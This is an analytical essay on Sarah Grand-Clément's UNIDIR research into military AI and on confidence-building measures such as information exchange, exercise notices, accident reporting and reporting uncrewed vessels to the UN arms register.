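# Sarah Grand-Clément on confidence-building measures for military AI

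## Grand-Clément's work and why uncertainty about military AI causes mistrust

Sarah Grand-Clément is a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where she studies how new technology affects conventional arms. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute in Geneva that depends on voluntary funding, and its authors do not speak for the UN. Grand-Clément's staff profile, UNIDIR's *Sarah Grand-Clément*, lists posts in two programmes, one on conventional weapons and one on security and technology. She also coordinates the institute's futures and foresight research, a field that uses methods such as horizon scanning, scenarios and serious games. Before joining UNIDIR, she worked on defence and security as a senior analyst at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation.

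Armed forces use AI for many tasks besides weapons, from planning routes to predicting which vehicles will break down, and outsiders can observe very little of this use. Grand-Clément worries that states feel less secure when they cannot tell what others have adopted. Diplomats have long addressed such uncertainty with confidence-building measures (CBMs), usually voluntary steps by which states share information or communicate so that others do not misread their military activity. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines CBMs more broadly, as planned procedures to prevent hostilities and escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries.

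### How a misreading becomes a fight

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into one another at sea, and each side's ships and aircraft made threatening movements against the other's. These encounters were dangerous because, for the minute or two that matter, a bomber practising an attack run looks exactly like a bomber making one. A captain who waits may lose the ship if the attack is real, but firing on a bomber that was only practising will look like an unprovoked attack to the other government. That government will want to respond, so a war could start even if nobody involved wants one.

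The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, neither navy may simulate attacks on the other's ships or shine lights on their bridges, and surveillance ships must keep a safe distance. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides report incidents through naval attachés and meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. The agreement leaves captains with fewer movements to guess about, though it doesn't limit the number of ships or what they carry.

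In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He spoke for one of the two parties, and the agreement may not have caused the decline. But both navies valued the arrangement enough to keep it after the Cold War, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records another round of the annual talks in Moscow in July 2018.

Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, places the agreement in a history that begins with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1975, at Helsinki, 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, and to notify each other of them and observe them voluntarily. The Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military data. Miotto,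 in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should now draw on the 2011 version of that document to address the risks of military AI, including misperception and unintended escalation.

Ships and large exercises are visible, but nobody outside a headquarters can see whether a staff officer or a program produced a supply schedule or a damage estimate. Grand-Clément's work addresses this uncertainty.

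### Who wrote what

In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, Grand-Clément (2023) argued that uncertainty about military AI causes mistrust. She was the report's sole author, and its reviewers included Giacomo Persi Paoli, Yasmin Afina and Ioana Puscas, who all later co-authored work with her.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025) includes confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI in a ten-step road map for governments. Persi Paoli, Afina, Grand-Clément, Puscas, Shimona Mohan and Jessica Abowitz wrote it together without identifying who wrote which parts, so no passage is evidence of Grand-Clément's views as distinct from those of the other five. UNIDIR's dedicated project on CBMs for AI was mainly Puscas's work. Grand-Clément also wrote a 2024 paper on military data with Afina, and she has worked on uncrewed vehicles.

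### The eighteen tasks before a strike

When Grand-Clément wrote the 2023 report, UN discussion of military AI had mostly concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which could select and attack targets without a person. She thought this focus was too narrow. She called selecting and engaging a target "downstream" tasks, and looked at the "upstream" tasks of analysis, planning, supply and training that come first.

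Grand-Clément reviewed the literature and consulted experts. In September 2022 she interviewed former military personnel, representatives of UN member states and technical specialists to check her list of tasks and the areas where AI might apply. At a workshop in October 2022, technical, military and research experts debated uses and effects. She held more interviews in August and September 2023 to refine and validate the results. She looked ahead to 2035 because that was soon enough to make realistic guesses while still allowing for slow military procurement. She included future capabilities that experts thought were "fairly certain" or "likely" to emerge by then.

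The outcome was a set of 18 tasks in four functional areas. For each task, Grand-Clément listed what AI could already do and what it might do by 2035.

| Functional area | One of its tasks | Feasible in 2023 | Expected by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control (8 tasks) | Choosing a weapon and the quantity needed | Suggest options from data in a single domain, such as land | Suggest options from data across several domains |
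| Information management (7 tasks) | Summarising the analysis of collected data | Write summaries automatically | Write more precise summaries fitted to the reader |
| Logistics (2 tasks) | Monitoring people and equipment | Predict maintenance needs | Predict the needs of deployed equipment from the progress of the mission |
| Training (1 task) | Training and simulation | Estimate losses in simulated operations | Better predict outcomes and an adversary's decisions |

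Some of these tasks are harmless, but the word "upstream" can make them all sound that way. Grand-Clément says that some upstream tasks have an indirect lethal effect. The first task on the list, target analysis, includes identifying the most relevant targets, which is close to selecting one.

She then sorted every capability into one or two of five categories (reasoning, perception, communication, planning and learning), adapting a scheme from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Capabilities expected by 2035 tended to fall under reasoning, which here means turning data into knowledge, and learning. One person did the sorting twice and compared the results, which checked consistency but not whether a second analyst would have agreed.

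Grand-Clément stresses that her lists cover what is technically feasible, not what armies have adopted. A capability can pass its tests and still never enter service because an army lacks the money, computing infrastructure or trained people, or does not want it. A defence ministry could therefore learn a good deal from the report about which capabilities a neighbour might have without learning which ones it has.

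### One task, from data to the use of force

The fourth task includes estimating collateral damage, the harm a strike would do to civilians and to things that are not targets. The estimate starts with data on how people live and move around a possible target. In 2023 software could already calculate basic "patterns of life", such as traffic trends and broad habits, and Grand-Clément's experts expected finer ones by 2035, separated by demographic group. The other main input is the weapon, since software can predict how destructive a given munition would be against a given target. Planners use such predictions to decide which weapon to use and how much of it. The software can use these inputs to offer several courses of action, from which a commander picks one.

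The estimate has already narrowed the choice by the time anyone decides which targets to engage. Grand-Clément argues that more detailed early analysis and faster production of courses of action can enable or speed up those decisions.

If the traffic data were a month old and a street market had since moved next to the target, the collateral damage estimate would be too low. The software would propose a larger weapon or a busier hour than it otherwise would, and the officer approving the strike would see a reassuring number with no sign of the market. This example is invented, but the 2023 report describes all of its weak points. Data collection can lag behind events on the ground. An opaque calculation is hard to contest, so people either distrust it or rely on it too much, and Grand-Clément names collateral damage estimates among the calculations where this matters.

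With good data, the same tool could spare civilians. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that AI could combine blast radius, population density and timing into advice on whether a strike would comply with the law of armed conflict. Whether the tool protects civilians or puts them at risk depends on an army's data, testing and officer training, and a foreign government can see almost none of that.

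### From low visibility to insecurity

Grand-Clément ends the 2023 report with a brief, tentative argument that leads towards confidence-building measures. She writes that decision makers may find AI less controversial in upstream tasks than in target selection, perhaps because it is less visible, and that this may make armies more likely to adopt it for those tasks. Yet uncertainty about which capabilities exist, and especially about who will integrate them and how, "can be a source of insecurity and also instability".

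Grand-Clément does not explain how uncertainty causes mistrust. One possible explanation comes from the road map's account of arms races, in which Persi Paoli and colleagues describe major powers investing heavily in military AI so as not to fall behind. A state that cannot tell whether its rival plans operations with AI has a reason to assume that it does, since underestimating the rival looks more dangerous than overestimating it. The state therefore speeds up its own programme, and the rival, seeing this and having no better information, does the same. Persi Paoli and colleagues fear that such competition will push unproven systems into service or turn the battlefield into a testing ground. They add that even talk of an arms race can tempt governments to cut back on testing.

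I would not be fair to the argument to treat every task alike.

Doubt about a rival's target analysis or choice of weapons could plausibly alarm a general staff, but doubt about its maintenance schedules probably would not. Low visibility can also prevent alarm, because a government does not worry about a neighbour's new planning software if it has not noticed it. Armies have always hidden their staff work, and Grand-Clément gives no case in which uncertainty about an upstream system set off a crisis. Her argument is helped by her point that even the people who use AI do not yet know its effects. A government could disclose everything it knows about its planning software and still not know how it would perform in a crisis.

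In the 2023 report, Grand-Clément asks states to consider the whole range of military tasks when they write national strategies, policies and guidelines on defence AI, and in multilateral discussions. She proposes no CBMs in it. Measures such as voluntary exchanges of information came two years later in the joint road map.

### Who controls the tempo

Several of the experts Grand-Clément consulted feared that AI would make operations too fast for people to keep up with. She is less worried, and argues that unless armies remove humans from all these processes, humans will still determine the pace through their part in the OODA loop, the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

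The road map describes a scenario in which two adversaries deploy AI systems that react to each other in microseconds, and a crisis intensifies before commanders can negotiate or intervene. Persi Paoli and colleagues use the term "flash wars" and call the scenario "perverse yet plausible", especially with AI agents on the horizon. They also describe a slower path to escalation, in which software that advises commanders recommends aggressive action, or commanders misunderstand its advice. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, also links faster operations to miscalculation and unintended escalation.

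The two positions are strictly compatible, because Grand-Clément assumes that people remain in the process, while in the flash war scenario they do not. The road map also does not show that she changed her mind. Its footnotes at this point cite Puscas's 2023 study of AI risks, and a flash war remains hypothetical.

Her reassurance is still weaker than it looks, because the pace depends on both sides. An army that keeps officers at every step may find, or merely suspect, that its opponent has not. Its officers must then either decide without enough time to think or accept that the other side will act first. Grand-Clément's own finding that quick upstream analysis can speed up decisions about force supports this concern. People may formally control the pace but have little practical freedom to slow it down. A state that could credibly show its rival where humans still decide would ease some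 of that pressure.

### The 2023 forecast in 2026

Grand-Clément concluded from her lists that a revolution in AI was unlikely in the near term, "at least as regards these specific military tasks". Most of the expected capabilities, including those in the table, improved on existing ones. She made an exception for generative AI, which produces text and images, because she thought it might play an important role as it matured.

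The workshop took place in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grand-Clément was still checking the list of capabilities for 2035 during the last interviews, in August and September 2023. By then, some of those capabilities were arriving, and experts disagreed about whether software that drafts reports or sends messages to the right people was a future capability or a current one.

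AI agents have since gone well beyond that list. *From intelligence to agency* (2025), UNIDIR's announcement of an October 2025 event in New York, describes them as systems that act on their own to achieve objectives, whereas earlier AI mostly processed information. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) see AI moving from a passive tool towards an "active executor" that increasingly defines and takes courses of action for its user. Agents built on language models can pursue complex goals and interact with one another under minimal human supervision. Lopez Conte (2026) examines the risks and possible safeguards in *Agentic AI and International Security*, a report UNIDIR published in November.

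As a technology forecast, the 2023 conclusion proved too cautious about three years into its twelve-year horizon. In most of Grand-Clément's entries, a program produces a recommendation, a prediction or a summary, and a person takes it to the next task. An agent differs in kind from these programs because it could go from sensor data to terrain analysis, then to a draft plan and a supply schedule, without a person handling each handover.

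It is harder to fault as a forecast about armies. Grand-Clément confined it to 18 military tasks and treated feasibility separately from adoption, and general progress in agents does not show how many headquarters use them. Experts were also still debating how much difference agents make. At the REAIM summit on military AI in February 2026, Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, discussed whether they pose fundamentally new challenges for international security.

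The error in the forecast strengthens her argument about uncertainty. Each jump in what AI can do adds to the capabilities a rival might have, and unless governments disclose more, other states are no better able to tell which of those capabilities are in use.

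## Four measures that states could agree on together

In their 2025 road map, Persi Paoli, Grand-Clément and four colleagues suggest four confidence-building measures: voluntary exchanges of information, advance notice of certain exercises or deployments that use AI, joint groups of technical experts from different militaries, and a mechanism for reporting accidents and near misses. The measures are part of a proposal for a UN process, but states could adopt them without the rest of it.

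The list is one sentence long and doesn't specify what a notice would contain or who would read an accident report. Puscas went into much more detail in her own UNIDIR project, which ran from 2022 to 2024. In 2023 she mapped the risks, separating failures of the technology (unsafe behaviour, hacking, mistakes in how people and machines work together) from dangers to international security such as miscalculation and escalation. In May 2024 delegates from every UN regional group scored a list of measures she had drawn up. Puscas included civilian AI wherever it affects international security, so her list overlaps only partly with the road map's.

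### A near collision

An invented example helps to test the measures. Two rival navies patrol the same strait. The northern navy holds an exercise with six uncrewed vessels that use AI to keep formation and avoid collisions. A southern frigate follows them to watch. One of the vessels suddenly turns towards the frigate, comes within 60 metres and veers away. Its software had mistaken a line of fishing floats for a boat and steered to avoid it.

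The frigate's captain knows none of this. The vessel has no crew to hail, and the captain has perhaps forty seconds to decide whether it is faulty, testing the frigate's reactions or carrying explosives. This time the captain holds fire. That evening the southern government has to decide what happened and whether to respond.

### Exchanging information

A state that joined a voluntary exchange would choose what to send. Puscas suggests sending its national AI strategy, an outline of how it checks whether new weapons are lawful, and lessons from testing. The state would share these with other governments and could also publish them. In the strait, the northern navy could have circulated its rule that uncrewed vessels carry no explosives on exercises and never fire without a person's order. A captain who knew the rule would have had some reason to think the turn was a fault.

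The captain would also have to believe it, and a rule in a vessel's software is harder to check than an exercise with troops and tanks. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document limited how many exercises involving more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks a state could hold in a year, and a foreign observer can count tanks. The navy could replace the software rule overnight with an update. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, adds that many AI models are opaque even to their developers. She argues that this opacity, together with AI's possible military impact, encourages states to keep their systems secret.

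States can partly answer the objection by showing how a system behaves. The UN's collection of tested military CBMs includes invitations to watch demonstrations of new weapons, so southern officers could watch the vessels avoid obstacles. But they would learn only about the software that the northern navy chose to run that day. Puscas accepts in her 2022 framing paper that verification is limited because CBMs are voluntary. Neither her later list nor the road map's includes software inspections, so the objection still stands on this point.

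Governments will also hold back what they consider secret. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, describes how a few states in the 2021–2025 UN working group on cyber security proposed openness about cyber capabilities but won no further support. The group settled for voluntary sharing of strategies, laws and good practice. Puscas proposes a similar compromise for legal reviews of AI weapons. A state would describe the steps and the departments involved but withhold sensitive details. A rival could learn from this how a navy intends to behave, but little about what its vessels can do.

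A state may also send false information, deliberately or by mistake. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have long had forms for declaring their laboratories, defence research and vaccine plants. According to Puscas, they submit few of these forms, and inconsistently, sometimes because they lack trained staff but more often because they lack the will. Some forms contain errors because officials ran out of time or agencies failed to coordinate. The recipient may be unable to tell such an error from a lie, so an honest mistake can also damage trust.

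Puscas replies that voluntary commitments acquire political force. When a government abruptly drops a practice it has followed for decades, others react sternly. That gives states a reason to keep reporting, but it does little to stop a state from lying in its annual reports when nobody can detect the lie.

### Announcing exercises

Notice of an exercise would have helped the captain most. If the northern navy had announced that six uncrewed vessels would practise avoiding collisions in the strait until Friday, the captain would have expected sudden turns and could have watched from further away. The notice would go to neighbouring states, or to every state in the scheme. States already have a model for what it should contain. In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space recommended that states announce planned launches and any manoeuvre that might endanger other spacecraft.

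The same experts proposed some questions to ask about any CBM, including who could confirm that a state had carried it out and what they would need to see. Both questions have good answers for an exercise notice. The southern navy could use its own radar to confirm that six vessels were where the notice had placed them, without examining any code.

Deciding which exercises should count is harder. Persi Paoli and colleagues refer only to "certain" exercises and give no threshold. An army that uses AI to plan its supplies or predict breakdowns uses it in almost every exercise, so a rule covering all AI would produce so many notices that nobody would read them. A rule limited to uncrewed vehicles manoeuvring near foreign forces would be practical, but it would leave out the planning and analysis software at the centre of Grand-Clément's 2023 argument.

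A notice can mislead, since an attacker could announce an exercise as cover for an attack. An honest notice can also be incomplete. Romansky points out that AI systems may produce unexpected results even when their developers have been open about their purpose, and rivals may misread those results. The northern navy could not have announced that its software would swerve around fishing floats, because the navy didn't know this would happen.

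### Bringing the engineers together

Persi Paoli and colleagues want experts from different militaries to share good practice on safety. Each side would send people to give the other's officers and engineers some account of how it tests its systems. Puscas suggests working-level talks on terms and standards, and regular meetings between militaries, perhaps yearly, to go through scenarios that could escalate. She adds that participants should spread the results within their own forces, which matters in the strait because the captain of a frigate would probably not have been at the meeting.

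Suppose the two navies' experts had met the previous winter and agreed that an uncrewed vessel must stop if it comes within 500 metres of a foreign warship. This would have prevented the near collision if the software had worked. But if the software had failed, the captain would have had more reason for alarm than without the agreement, because breaking an agreed rule looks deliberate. The experts would therefore also need to discuss how the stopping mechanism might fail and make sure that captains knew about those possible failures.

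Secrecy is hardest to get around here, because an engineer who explains how a navigation system fails also reveals how to make it fail. Puscas suggests that experts could draw on existing civilian standards, which would at least let them start with material that neither side needs to hide, though they may not get much further. The Biological Weapons Convention once had a measure to promote contacts between scientists, including exchanges for joint research, but its members deleted it in 2011.

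The lack of shared definitions may be less of an obstacle than it looks. In the UN cyber talks, some states wanted a common glossary, but others objected that the work would take too long and fail. Dominioni records that the group eventually encouraged states to share their own definitions. Delegates at Puscas's workshop noted that states had developed CBMs for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is.

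### Reporting accidents

After the near collision, the northern navy could report that its software had mistaken floats for a boat and explain how it had fixed the fault. The southern government would then have an explanation other than that its rival had tested the frigate on purpose, and other navies could check their own vessels for the same mistake. Persi Paoli and colleagues present the mechanism as a way for states "to learn collectively" but do not say who would receive the reports. That would affect how frank the reports were, since a navy might tell one neighbour about a fault that it would never describe to every UN member.

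Such a report would arrive too late to help the captain. At Puscas's workshop, delegates also raised the idea of a mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour. If it worked immediately and the northern controllers were watching the vessel, they could radio the frigate as soon as the vessel left its course.

A navy that had deliberately sent the vessel at the frigate could blame the software, and a channel for accident reports would make that excuse look respectable. The vessel's logs might show what happened, but the northern navy would control them. Puscas lists deception among the common problems of CBMs, but neither her proposed measures nor the road map's four include a test for telling an honest accident report from a false one.

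Governments are also reluctant to promise to reveal weaknesses. In the cyber talks, some states wanted to make responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities a global CBM. As Dominioni recounts, the 2023 progress report listed the idea among proposals with mixed support, and the next two reports left it out of their text on CBMs. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a smaller group, had already agreed in 2016 to encourage such reporting.

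Puscas's survey gives some idea of what governments might accept. Delegates scored each suggestion from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability, meaning political feasibility, and impact, meaning the good they expected the measure to do.

| Road map measure | Closest suggestions in Puscas's survey | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Publish lessons from AI testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
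| Information exchange | Publish an outline of how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Notice of exercises | None | – | – |
| Expert groups | Working-level talks on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Expert groups | Military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Accident reports | Unofficial exchanges between scientists, on topics such as incident reporting | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The differences are small, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. Still, delegates found a new international mechanism for discussing safety less acceptable, giving it a score of 2.8. Puscas thinks some states feared duplicating existing work or lacked the staff for another process. This is discouraging for accident reports, since states would probably need a new mechanism to receive them. The survey also did not cover advance notice of exercises, the road map's most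 practical measure.

### Someone to call

None of the four measures would by itself give the southern government someone to telephone that evening. The American and Soviet navies had their attachés for this, and in the UN cyber talks a list of contacts became the centre of discussion. Future discussions of military AI could learn from the history of that list. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what they could learn from cyber diplomacy more broadly, including about confidence building.

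A UN expert group first mentioned national contacts for cyber crises in 2013. States agreed in 2022 to set up a global directory of these contacts and launched it in May 2024, by which time 92 states had named one. A few weeks later, the UN's disarmament office emailed the contacts and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The contacts took part in a first simulated crisis in March 2025.

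Dominioni finds that proposals for such tests and exercises got little support early on, when states were still arguing about sovereignty and possible misuse. They gained more support once states saw them as ways to make the directory work. By 2024 the group had agreed on eight voluntary CBMs, and several delegations then resisted adding more until states had put those eight into practice. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* shows the directory on the July 2026 agenda of the working group's successor body.

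The cyber experience suggests that states should start with a routine measure for military AI, such as a list of duty officers who can answer questions about uncrewed vessels. The list would reveal no secrets, and anyone could test it by sending a message. A reply within 24 hours would come too late to help the captain, but it could reach the southern government before that government decided how to respond. The notice of the exercise could include the duty officer's number so that questions could be answered sooner.

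The pace is less encouraging, because military AI will need a contact directory sooner than cyber got one. The cyber directory took eleven years from first mention to launch, and according to RUSI's *UN Norms*, the UN's cyber negotiations began 21 years before the working group finished in 2025.

### Neighbours and rivals

Regional groups may move faster than global ones. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask bodies such as the African Union, the EU and the Organization of American States to develop CBMs for their own security conditions and to set up networks to share good practice. They argue that states that face particular threats can agree on more concrete steps, and that the results could then inform global talks. They also want regions to exchange ideas with each other so that none becomes an echo chamber.

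Experience in cyber diplomacy supports them. The OSCE adopted its first cyber CBMs in 2013, ten years before the UN working group agreed on an initial global list, and states explicitly built the global directory on regional experience. A regional agreement could also be far more specific than a global one. The two navies in the example could settle safe distances for one strait without the approval of 193 governments.

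Some delegates at Puscas's workshop worried that small groups might develop local ideas of risk that nobody could later reconcile, and that malicious actors could move to countries without constraints. Most delegates treated regional and global measures as complementary. The worry about fragmentation seems fairly weak for accidents between neighbours, since a local rule can prevent a collision even if a different rule applies in another ocean. It is stronger for the spread of software, which crosses regions easily.

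Miotto proposes drawing on the Vienna Document, an existing regional agreement. OSCE members have decades of experience with its notices, observers and inspections. These routines could cover uncrewed vessels at an exercise with little change, but not planning software. States would need a trigger other than the number of troops or tanks.

Romansky draws lessons for global talks from the EU's AI Act of 2024. She recommends turning broad principles into practice, concentrating on risks, involving people outside government and investing in an oversight body that works with information. The Act is not a model for a voluntary deal between enemies, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes and is legally binding on EU members. Its focus on risk could still help a regional group decide which exercises to announce. The group should clearly announce an exercise that brings an uncrewed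 vessel close to a foreign warship, but needn't announce one that only uses software to schedule repairs.

A voluntary scheme may also attract only states that already trust one another. This risk depends a good deal on the forum. interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* notes that regional groups often include neighbours with strained relations as well as like-minded partners. The OSCE, for instance, includes both the United States and Russia. Delegates at Puscas's workshop recalled that CBMs were usually agreed between adversaries, as with the 1963 hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

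Rivals also took part in the cyber talks. The United States and China both had early doubts about the contact directory, and Dominioni credits a step-by-step approach with making a compromise possible. To reach it, states settled for modest measures, agreeing to name contacts and share strategies but avoiding commitments to reveal their capabilities. A similar agreement on military AI might bring in the governments that most need to talk, but it would leave them with much of their uncertainty about each other's systems.

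Where governments are not ready even for that, academics can use unofficial talks to explore ideas that their governments would not yet propose, though they cannot carry out measures such as announcing naval exercises in advance. UNIDIR (2026) describes a meeting to exchange good practice on CBMs for military AI with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which works on unofficial talks between the United States and China.

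## What a single state could disclose about its arms, data and policies

Without waiting for an agreement with other states, a government can report the uncrewed vessels it buys, explain how it handles the data used for its AI systems, or publish the rules its officers follow. Grand-Clément has co-written papers relevant to all three.

### A register with a size limit

Vessels are the easiest of these to count, and states can already report them to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The General Assembly set up the Register in 1991, hoping that openness about arms would prevent the misperceptions behind arms races. By 31 May each year, governments report the major weapons they imported and exported in the previous calendar year, in seven categories from battle tanks to missiles. They also report small arms, and may add their existing stocks and what they bought from their own industry.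 Reporting is voluntary, but 175 states have reported at least once, according to UNODA. The biggest exporters report fairly consistently, so the Register covers about 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume.

Category VI (warships) covers armed military vessels that displace at least 500 tonnes, and lighter ones that can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025) found that very few uncrewed vessels meet either condition. None of those with a known weight exceeded 500 tonnes. Most of the armed ones weighed between one and ten tonnes and carried missiles with a range under 11 kilometres. One exception, the Turkish Marlin, has fired a missile with a range of 40 to 50 kilometres.

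The three researchers searched public sources from 2019 to 2024 and found 60 development programmes in 17 countries. Almost half of the vessels had weapons or could carry them, and only 7 per cent could not. For the rest, the researchers couldn't tell. This unknown share was highest among underwater vessels, at 53 per cent. The result partly supports Grand-Clément's worry about uncertainty, since even specialists looking for this information often couldn't find it.

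The researchers also verified 43 attacks, with the yearly count rising from one in 2019 to at least 22 in 2024. All but two took place in the Black Sea or the Red Sea, mostly in Russia's war against Ukraine and the Houthi campaign against shipping, so the rise is poor evidence of how other navies behave. The true total may be higher, because the researchers left out anything they could not verify. They describe all 43 as attacks by armed vessels when explaining their method, but later put the armed share of incidents at 74 per cent, which would be 32 of the 43.

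### Four ways to report small vessels

Suppose the northern navy in the strait bought its six vessels abroad, and each weighs eight tonnes and can carry a missile with a range of ten kilometres. Under the present rules, neither the navy nor the seller would have any reason to report them.

García García and colleagues offer four ways to change this. The mildest is to keep the thresholds and ask states to note when a qualifying warship has no crew, as an expert group on the Register had already recommended in 2022. The six vessels would still go unreported, and the researchers concede that states would probably disclose little more than they do now.

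A second option is to lower the thresholds. A five-tonne limit would cover the six vessels, but also crewed coastal patrol boats, which nobody regards as a threat to international peace. The researchers doubt that states would agree to so much extra paperwork.

Under the third option, states would rename Category VI and add a subcategory for armed uncrewed vessels with its own technical description, leaving the definition of a crewed warship unchanged. States have done this twice for aircraft, adding uncrewed combat aircraft to Category IV in 2016 and uncrewed attack helicopters to Category V in 2022.

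The fourth option is to create an entirely new category for armed uncrewed vessels. The researchers think states are unlikely to do this, since they did not do so for aircraft. The researchers do not rank the four options, but the third looks best on their evidence. It would cover the six vessels, has a precedent, and is the only option they raise no specific doubt about.

Even good technical descriptions go out of date. *Armed and dangerous*, Grand-Clément's summary of three 2024 webinars on uncrewed aircraft, records a warning that classifications become obsolete unless someone updates them. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism partly avoids this problem by classifying systems according to the threat they pose and the damage they can do. *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*, by Bajon and Grand-Clément, describes research on vehicles that can both fly and travel underwater, which would not fit neatly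 into a list that separates aircraft from ships. Experts normally review the Register only every three years.

Domestic production is a larger gap. If the northern navy had built the vessels in its own yard, there would be no import to report under any of the four options. Few states use the Register to report what they buy at home, and García García and colleagues suggest that governments discuss treating such purchases in the same way as international transfers. The Register would still not cover many of the boats non-state groups use, such as speedboats and fishing vessels they convert themselves.

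### What the experts did with the proposal

The paper came out in February 2025, in time for the expert group reviewing the Register in 2024 and 2025. Grand-Clément had already been giving diplomats background for such reviews. *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground, and Maritime Systems* (Grand-Clément 2023) compared the technology across the three domains, partly as a technical guide for the Register's experts.

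The group does not seem to have adopted the third or fourth option. UNODA still lists Category VI as "Warships", although the titles of Categories IV and V now mention uncrewed aircraft. This evidence is inconclusive because UNODA's list of resolutions on the Register stops at 2022, and states could change a category's description without changing its title.

In October 2025, one delegation told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was sceptical about attempts to widen the Register, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. It recalled that states had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, including to define arms embargoes. If governments expect others to use their reports against them, they have good reason to report less.

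The same gap exists in the Arms Trade Treaty, which took its list of weapons from the Register as it stood in December 2014. Grand-Clément spoke to one of the treaty's working groups about uncrewed vessels and the treaty's scope in March 2026, according to the slides in Small Arms Survey's *Maritime Security and the ATT* (2026). Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, warned in August that some uncrewed and autonomous weapons may still fall outside the treaty.

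### A list of boats and the software inside them

With a complete entry in the Register, the southern government would have known that its neighbour had six armed uncrewed vessels and who had sold them. It might also have known the model, but only if the buying or selling state had filled in the optional column for describing items, which many states leave empty. An analyst could use the model's name to look up what the manufacturer advertises.

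None of this would show how much the vessels do without human control. A person on shore may be steering a vessel that has no crew. Bajon and Grand-Clément use "autonomy" for AI that navigates and identifies objects, and treat automation in the use of a weapon separately. The legal article *From technology to law* covers sea drones with very different degrees of human involvement. Two vessels could look identical in the Register even if only one needs an officer's order to fire.

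The owner can also change the software after delivery without affecting what is reported. García García and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows because states report the transfer of a vehicle. States could wait until May 2026 to report a vessel delivered in January 2025, and the entry would be the same even if the navy had since installed software that let the vessel choose its own targets. Planning software, which worried Grand-Clément in 2023, does not have to come with a vehicle.

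I think the count is still worth having. An update can make six boats more dangerous, but it can't increase their number, which a rival can check with ordinary surveillance.

### Where the data goes wrong

The northern vessel turned because its software misidentified fishing floats as a boat. Errors like this often begin in the data, the subject of *Bytes and Battles* (2024), which Afina and Grand-Clément wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

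Armies have little suitable data for training AI. The data is scattered among services, allies and contractors, who may classify it or refuse to share it. A model trained on too little data can be too simple for a complicated task. Armies can generate artificial data, but it may not resemble the real world closely enough. They can also use civilian data, but they often cannot find out where it came from or why it was collected.

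Afina and Grand-Clément illustrate the danger with a test that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch publicised in 2020. Google's image software labelled a handheld thermometer a "gun" when the hand holding it was dark-skinned and an "electronic device" when the hand was fair-skinned. In a targeting system, the same bias could make a civilian look like a combatant. Even accurate data can lead to errors, since a program that learned to recognise fighters by their weapons would misidentify civilians in a region where they customarily carry guns.

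Testing needs data that represents the conditions in which the army will use the system. Developers should also try to fool the model with misleading inputs, and repeat earlier tests after every change to check that it hasn't broken anything. Once the system is in use, conditions diverge from the historical data, and an operation may move too fast for anyone to clean and label new data. An enemy may also plant false data. These problems vary by task. An army probably has plenty of sound data on engine failures, but much less on how civilians live near a possible target, a difficulty Grand-Clément had already raised in 2023.

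Afina and Grand-Clément want armies to reduce the errors by borrowing from civilian practice. People should monitor how the army collects and uses data to correct inaccurate or discriminatory results early. Developers should gather data for a defined purpose and turn legal and ethical rules into technical requirements. Afina and Grand-Clément also point to guidance for police forces from Interpol and a UN crime research institute. The guidance covers where training data comes from and what it contains, both for systems a force buys and for those it builds.

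### What a state could say about its data

Afina and Grand-Clément write about responsible use, not reassuring rivals, so the link to confidence building is an inference. Some of the practices they describe would matter more to a foreign government than others. A promise to repeat safety tests after every update would partly address the problem that software changes. The southern government might also have welcomed a list of the conditions in which the northern navy had tested its vessels. If the list had left out fishing floats, southern officers could have pointed out that the strait is full of them.

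The list would raise the same secrecy problem as talks between engineers. Better data also makes a weapon more effective, so a rival may be alarmed that a missile is more likely to hit a headquarters, even while welcoming the lower risk of it hitting a market by mistake.

Other governments have a more direct interest in an army's rules on personal data, because the data may be about their own citizens. Ukraine's armed forces reportedly received facial recognition technology from the US company Clearview AI that had been trained on more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network. By publishing a rule on such data, a state would show foreign governments how its army intends to treat this information.

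A few defence ministries already publish data strategies. Afina and Grand-Clément compare those of Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all treat security, access and trustworthiness as important. In their 2023 strategies, the Dutch and American ministries acknowledge that they still need policies on practices such as labelling. A foreign reader learns about the ministries' ambitions from these documents, but very little about the data in any particular system.

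### Openness abroad and understanding at home

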